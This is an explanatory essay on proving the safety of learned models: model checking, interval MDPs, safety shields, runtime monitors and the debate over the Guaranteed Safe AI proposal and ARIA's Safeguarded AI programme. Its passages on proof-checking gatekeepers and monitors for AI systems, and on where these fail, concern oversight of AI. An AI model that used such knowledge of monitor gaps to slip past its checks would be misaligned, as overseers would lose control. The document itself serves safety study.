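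The language model had only 7 billion parameters, and the test covered one simple world. In Montezuma's Revenge, Dong and colleagues' agent got as far with a language model's predictions as with either of two programs. The test in the simple world is therefore good evidence that a correct program is worth having, but it doesn't establish much about what larger language models can predict.

To count as "verified", a program only had to run without errors and keep certain stated conditions true on a set of test states. With a weaker language model, every program passed these checks, but none was correct in every branch.

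Comparing several programs worked better. Across 30 programs, disagreement with the majority identified every error with no false alarms. Like other comparisons between models, this method misses mistakes that all the programs share, such as a rule missing from the instructions used to write them.

### What a reader could add

Reading a program can expose errors in rules that rarely apply, because a line that runs once in a thousand games takes no longer to read than one that runs on every move. Someone who compared the program with the full rulebook could see that it wrongly declares a draw at the 100-move limit whatever material is left. But a reader who had only the incomplete rules the language model had would miss this error, because the program matches those rules perfectly.

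Aguilar Martín relied on this himself when he looked in a program's code to decide whether it had learned the tie-break, then compared his answer with how well the program played. But he knew which rule to look for. None of the planning studies described here gave people a rulebook and a program that left out part of it, without telling them what was missing, and counted how many noticed.

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes repairing a transition model by showing people two imagined trajectories and asking which is more realistic, since people can easily spot an agent passing through a wall. With 1,600 answers, concentrated where several versions of the model disagreed, accuracy in a 10 × 10 maze rose from 87.6% to 97.2%. However, the answers came from a program that knew the true transitions, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would have been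 right.

By the formula for random tests, a hundred random games have a 92% chance of exposing a missing rule with a rarity of 2.5%, but only a 10% chance at a rarity of 0.1%. In the Tug of War experiment, people who followed the review procedure found 23% of the bugs. If readers found missing rules at the same rate, which is only a guess, they would do better than a hundred random games for any rule with a rarity below about 0.26%.

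An engineer can also use the rulebook to write tests, setting up for each rule a position in which that rule decides what happens. For example, a test at move 100 with both generals alive and unequal material would have exposed the missing tie-break, however rarely that position comes up in random play. Like query rules, such tests work even if the program isn't readable, but someone must have written the rule down.

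## Proving safety properties of a learned model

Handwritten tests cover only the situations their authors thought of. If a transition model is explicit, model-checking software can check a property in every situation the model can reach. An engineer states the property exactly, and the software computes the worst outcome that any sequence of actions could produce. It returns either a counterexample or a proof that the property holds.

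### What the software computes

Suppose the cart has to cross a wet aisle six sections long, starting with a full battery, and the staff accept at most a 5% chance of a skid per trip. With a skid probability of 0.2 per fast move, the software works backwards from the bay:

| Sections left | Highest possible chance of a skid |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0.2 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 |
| 5 or 6 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.488 |

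The property fails because the plan "fast, charge, fast, fast" ends in a skid 48.8% of the time. The engineer can also check only the planner's own choices instead of every possible plan. If the planner always drives slowly on wet floors, the software can prove that the cart never skids in the model, whatever its distance and charge.

Verification software needs states, actions and probabilities in a form it can process, but they don't have to be readable to people. Replacing the label "wet, six sections left" with "state 4,117" would not change the result. A readable model can also be impossible to check, because no software can answer every question about every program.

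Either way, the proof applies only to the model. If the cart had learned a skid probability of 0.05, the software would correctly prove that no plan skids more than 15% of the time in the model, while the real cart could skid on almost half its trips. A proof also fails to show that the real cart is safe if the symbol "wet" has the wrong grounding, or if the engineer has misjudged what the formal specification permits.

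### From an estimate to an interval

Small errors in a probability grow over a long run. Suppose the estimated chance of failure is 0.1% per step, with a confidence interval from 0.05% to 0.3%. The chance of at least one failure in 100 steps is 1 − (1 − p)^100:

| Chance of failure per step | Over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 0.3% | 26% |

If the limit is 10%, the model passes when checked with its best estimate but fails when checked with the upper end of the interval. An interval Markov decision process keeps the whole range of probabilities for every transition. The software assumes the least favourable probabilities that the intervals allow, so its proof holds for every model within them. *Robust Markov decision processes* are more general and allow sets of possible probabilities with other shapes.

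For the cart that skidded once in 20 fast trips, a standard 95% interval for the skid probability runs from 0.1% to 25%. At 25%, driving fast returns about 1.5 and driving slowly returns 7.1, so a planner that uses the worst case in the interval drives slowly. The true value of 20% lies inside the interval, so the error in the estimate does no harm.

Such proofs require a large amount of data. By the same method, 1,000 steps without a failure show only that the chance of failure over 100 steps is below 31%. Getting that below 1% takes about 37,000 steps without a failure. These figures are for a single transition, and each transition needs about three times as much data if the 95% confidence has to cover 1,000 transitions at once.

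### The simulation lemma

A general result, the simulation lemma, limits how far a model's predicted return can be from the true one. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the original version for rewards between 0 and 1:

```
error in return  ≤  εR / (1 - γ)  +  γ εT / (2 (1 - γ)²)
```

Here εR is the largest error in the reward for a step, and εT is the largest L1 error in the transitions. The L1 error is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of every next state. If a machine breaks down with probability 0.005 and the model predicts that it never does, the probabilities of "breaks down" and "keeps running" are both off by 0.005, so the L1 error is 0.01.

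With a discount factor of 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. An L1 error of 0.01 in the transition model then allows an error of 49.5 in the return, even if the reward function is perfect. An error of 0.01 in the reward would add only 1, because the bound divides reward error by 1 − γ and transition error by (1 − γ)².

Lobel and Parr proved that the original limit is higher than necessary. It adds another 0.5% of misplaced probability at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 100%, which is impossible. Their corrected limit for the same numbers is about 33, and the machine can produce an error that large. Suppose it earns 1 per step until it breaks down, and nothing afterwards. Its true return is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.995), or about 67, but the model predicts 100.

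A better proof cannot lower the limit of 33, because an example reaches it. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements must come from how the model is trained. Checking a specific model can still give a much better guarantee than the lemma, which assumes that the error is as large as possible in every state and always in the worst direction. If the cart's only uncertain transition is driving fast on a wet floor, a planner that never does so loses nothing to that uncertainty.

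### Shields learned from data

A shield uses this kind of calculation while the agent is running. It blocks actions whose risk is above a limit and lets the agent choose among the rest, so the policy can be a neural network that nobody has verified.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that builds the shield while the agent trains. The method counts what follows each action, turns the counts into probability intervals, and uses the model checker PRISM to compute the risks. In the paper's example, an action has a 10% to 30% chance of leading to an unsafe state, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the 10% figure and allows it.

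A robust shield can stop the agent from learning. If it blocks fast driving after one skid in 20 trips, the cart collects no more data on fast driving, and the interval never narrows. An optimistic shield avoids this at the risk of more skids.

Their shield also doesn't count risks the agent has already taken. Suppose each fast move has a 4% chance of a skid and the limit is 5%. The shield allows each one because the cart could drive slowly afterwards, but three fast moves have an 11.5% chance of at least one skid. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) solves this by giving the agent a risk budget for the whole run. After one fast move, the cart has only about 1% left, so the shield blocks another.

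The experiments tested shields on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for every state and action. Shields built from intervals met the required safety level in every case where the software could construct one. With small to moderate samples, shields built from single best estimates often fell short of that level, but their agents tended to earn high rewards, so an engineer who looked only at reward would have chosen the less safe design.

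With little data, the interval shields were more cautious and earned less reward. In one version of Pacman, the smallest samples made the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the limit. The safety measurements were fairly coarse, with 15 test episodes per configuration and three random seeds, so the proof is stronger evidence for the method than the experiment is.

The proof depends on an assumption that data cannot confirm. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that no number of samples can by itself rule out an unseen outcome. In their experiments, they therefore assumed either that the possible outcomes of each action were known or that every possible outcome had at least some minimum probability. With a minimum of 1%, about 370 identical results in a row would rule out another outcome for one state and action at 95% confidence. If carts can also tip over once in 10,000 fast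 turns, the 1% minimum is wrong and the proof does not cover tipping. Brorholt and colleagues also assume that the possible outcomes are known. A person who knows carts could add "tips over" to the list of outcomes if the list is readable.

### Making shields explainable

A shield is usually a large table of allowed actions. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis, describes it as a sort of black box for the user, who learns that an action is blocked but not why. The thesis suggests decision trees as one remedy.

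Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, developed such trees. Their method first sorts states by the risk of the available actions:

| Category | Risk | What the shield allows | Cart example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Every action is within the limit | Everything | Dry floor |
| Critical | Some actions exceed the limit | Actions within the limit | Wet floor, where fast driving is blocked |
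| Dangerous | Every action exceeds the limit | The least risky action | Wheels already slipping |
| Unsafe | The violation has happened | Nothing | Cart in the racking |

One decision tree shows which category a state belongs to. A second shows which actions the shield allows in states like the current one. If the user asks about a blocked action, the system shows the most likely ways it could lead to a violation, even if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. On a simulated frozen lake, for example, the limit was a 7.5% chance of falling into a hole. To explain why the agent could not move north from one cell, the system showed paths into holes with a total probability of 8%.

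These are the sizes for some of their tasks, counting the nodes in each tree:

| Task | Entries in the shield's table | Whole shield as one tree | Category tree | Action tree, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, two lanes | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Highway, three lanes | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45 |
| Taxiing aircraft | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |

The category trees are small but still classify every state in the model correctly. On the three-lane highway, though, most of the reduction in size comes from using a tree, not from splitting it into levels. The split helps a driver who wants to understand one situation more than it helps an auditor who has to check the whole shield, because the auditor would need the action tree for every critical or dangerous leaf. A dozen average-sized action trees would bring the total above 555 nodes. The trees also rely partly on features that people supply,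 such as the distance to the nearest hole.

Rieder and colleagues measured explainability by the number of nodes in the tree. They did not test the trees on people, but they list a user study as future work. Even if people understood a tree perfectly, it would explain only the risks in the model. If the model lacked a patch of ice, the tree's explanation for driving onto it would still be clear and consistent.

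### Checking that the model still fits

Model checkers that list every state have difficulty with continuous quantities such as speed and distance. A proof can cover every value if it works with the equations directly. Suppose the cart accelerates at 1 m/s² and brakes at 2 m/s², and its controller makes a decision every tenth of a second. If the cart is moving at 1 m/s, accelerating until the next decision would move it 0.105 m and raise its speed to 1.1 m/s. Stopping from there would take another 1.1²/(2 × 2), or about 0.30 m. The cart may therefore accelerate only if the obstacle is more than 0.41 m away. The same rule covers every speed and distance when it is written with symbols instead of these numbers. The engineer proves that a cart that starts safely and follows the rule never hits the obstacle, however many decisions it makes.

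In 2018, Nathan Fulton and André Platzer developed a method that applies such proofs to reinforcement learning. According to *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the method derives two checks from the proof. A controller monitor checks that the proof allows each action. A model monitor compares the real system's movements with the equations, because the proof no longer applies if they differ.

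If the cart's brakes have worn down to 1 m/s², for example, it needs 0.71 m instead of 0.41 m. The model monitor would detect this within a tenth of a second of braking, when the speed has fallen to 1.0 m/s instead of 0.9. But if the cart accelerated with 0.42 m to spare, it now has 0.21 m left and needs 0.5 m to stop, so the warning comes too late. Testing the brakes in an empty aisle at the start of each shift would give the warning in time.

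### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending these methods to much more capable AI systems. In this design, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks for a proof that the outputs meet the specification. The outputs must pass this check before the system can act on the world.

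The AI system itself can remain unreadable. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, thinks that verifying the internals of large networks such as transformers is unlikely to be practical. Instead, the network can produce a plan and a proof that the plan is safe. A simple "gatekeeper" then checks the proof, which is much easier than finding one. People still need to understand the world model and the specification, because the proof assumes that both are correct. Nora Ammann, another advocate, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the approach has the advantage of stating these assumptions openly, in models that people can audit.

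### Can anyone model enough of the world?

Critics doubt that anyone can write a good enough world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this did not prove that the landing would succeed. In one analysis he cites, software accounted for only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions.

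The hardest case Dickson discusses is proving that a DNA sequence is harmless. He argues that predicting a new virus's effects precisely would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds also says the biology required is far beyond the state of the art.

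Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts a temperature below 50 degrees supports a proof that a material with a melting point of 60 degrees won't melt, even if it can't predict the temperature more closely. She calls this a sound overapproximation, meaning that the model allows for everything that can really happen and perhaps more. For a virus, she suggests checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell by interacting with a protein on the cell's surface. If none could, the virus can't infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which she accepts.

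The test is a good answer to the demand for a complete simulation, but it is sound only if it never misses an interaction that lets a virus in, and biologists would still have to establish that. A commenter on the original proposal objected that caution helps little because most of the difficulty is in predicting the world at all. The shields for Pacman had this problem on a small scale, since a model learned from too little data allowed for so many possibilities that no policy could be proved safe.

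Ammann also proposes a runtime monitor and a backup controller. The software then only has to prove that, for the next few steps, the system will stay in states from which the backup can recover. This proof is much easier, but someone still has to model what the backup can do. The cart's backup is its brakes, so worn brakes would make both the main controller and the backup fail.

Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted, calls it "vaporware" and says he would love to see a demonstration. He supports runtime monitoring but thinks it would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. This is a fair criticism of the proposal's name but a less fair one of its method, because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and a monitor checks whether it is.

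The two sides disagree less about where proofs are feasible. Ammann thinks they are best suited to fields with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and unpromising for chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite such closed domains to show that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to show that it is important. The narrower claim that proofs are feasible in closed domains is enough for a warehouse cart.

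### From power grids to software

The main programme pursuing these ideas is Safeguarded AI, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds with £59 million. It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple. The original plan was to train specialised AI systems and demonstrate them in physical settings such as energy and supply chains, but the programme has since changed course twice.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the plan to train specialised systems. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for the training to tools for writing and checking formal models. It later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and moved its main focus to cybersecurity.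 According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight projects now share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Existing projects on physical systems continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains. Its team interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber threats. The change also moves the programme to the area where proofs have the best record. HACMS, an earlier US programme, produced verified software that withstood sustained attacks by security testers, including on a crewed helicopter. A program's code is already a formal object, so the gap between a model and what it describes is much smaller than for a biological virus or a wet floor. Success in cybersecurity would therefore be weak evidence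 about whether anyone can write a sound model of a physical system. Ammann, who now directs the programme, still plans to extend the work to physical systems as the tools mature.

Ammann also expects the human part of the work to become more important as AI systems take over the search for proofs. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, she writes that trust will then depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people need to audit carefully. The programme therefore wants tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. For the cart, such a tool might prompt auditors to consider what happens if the brakes are worn, which no proof from the original equations would do.
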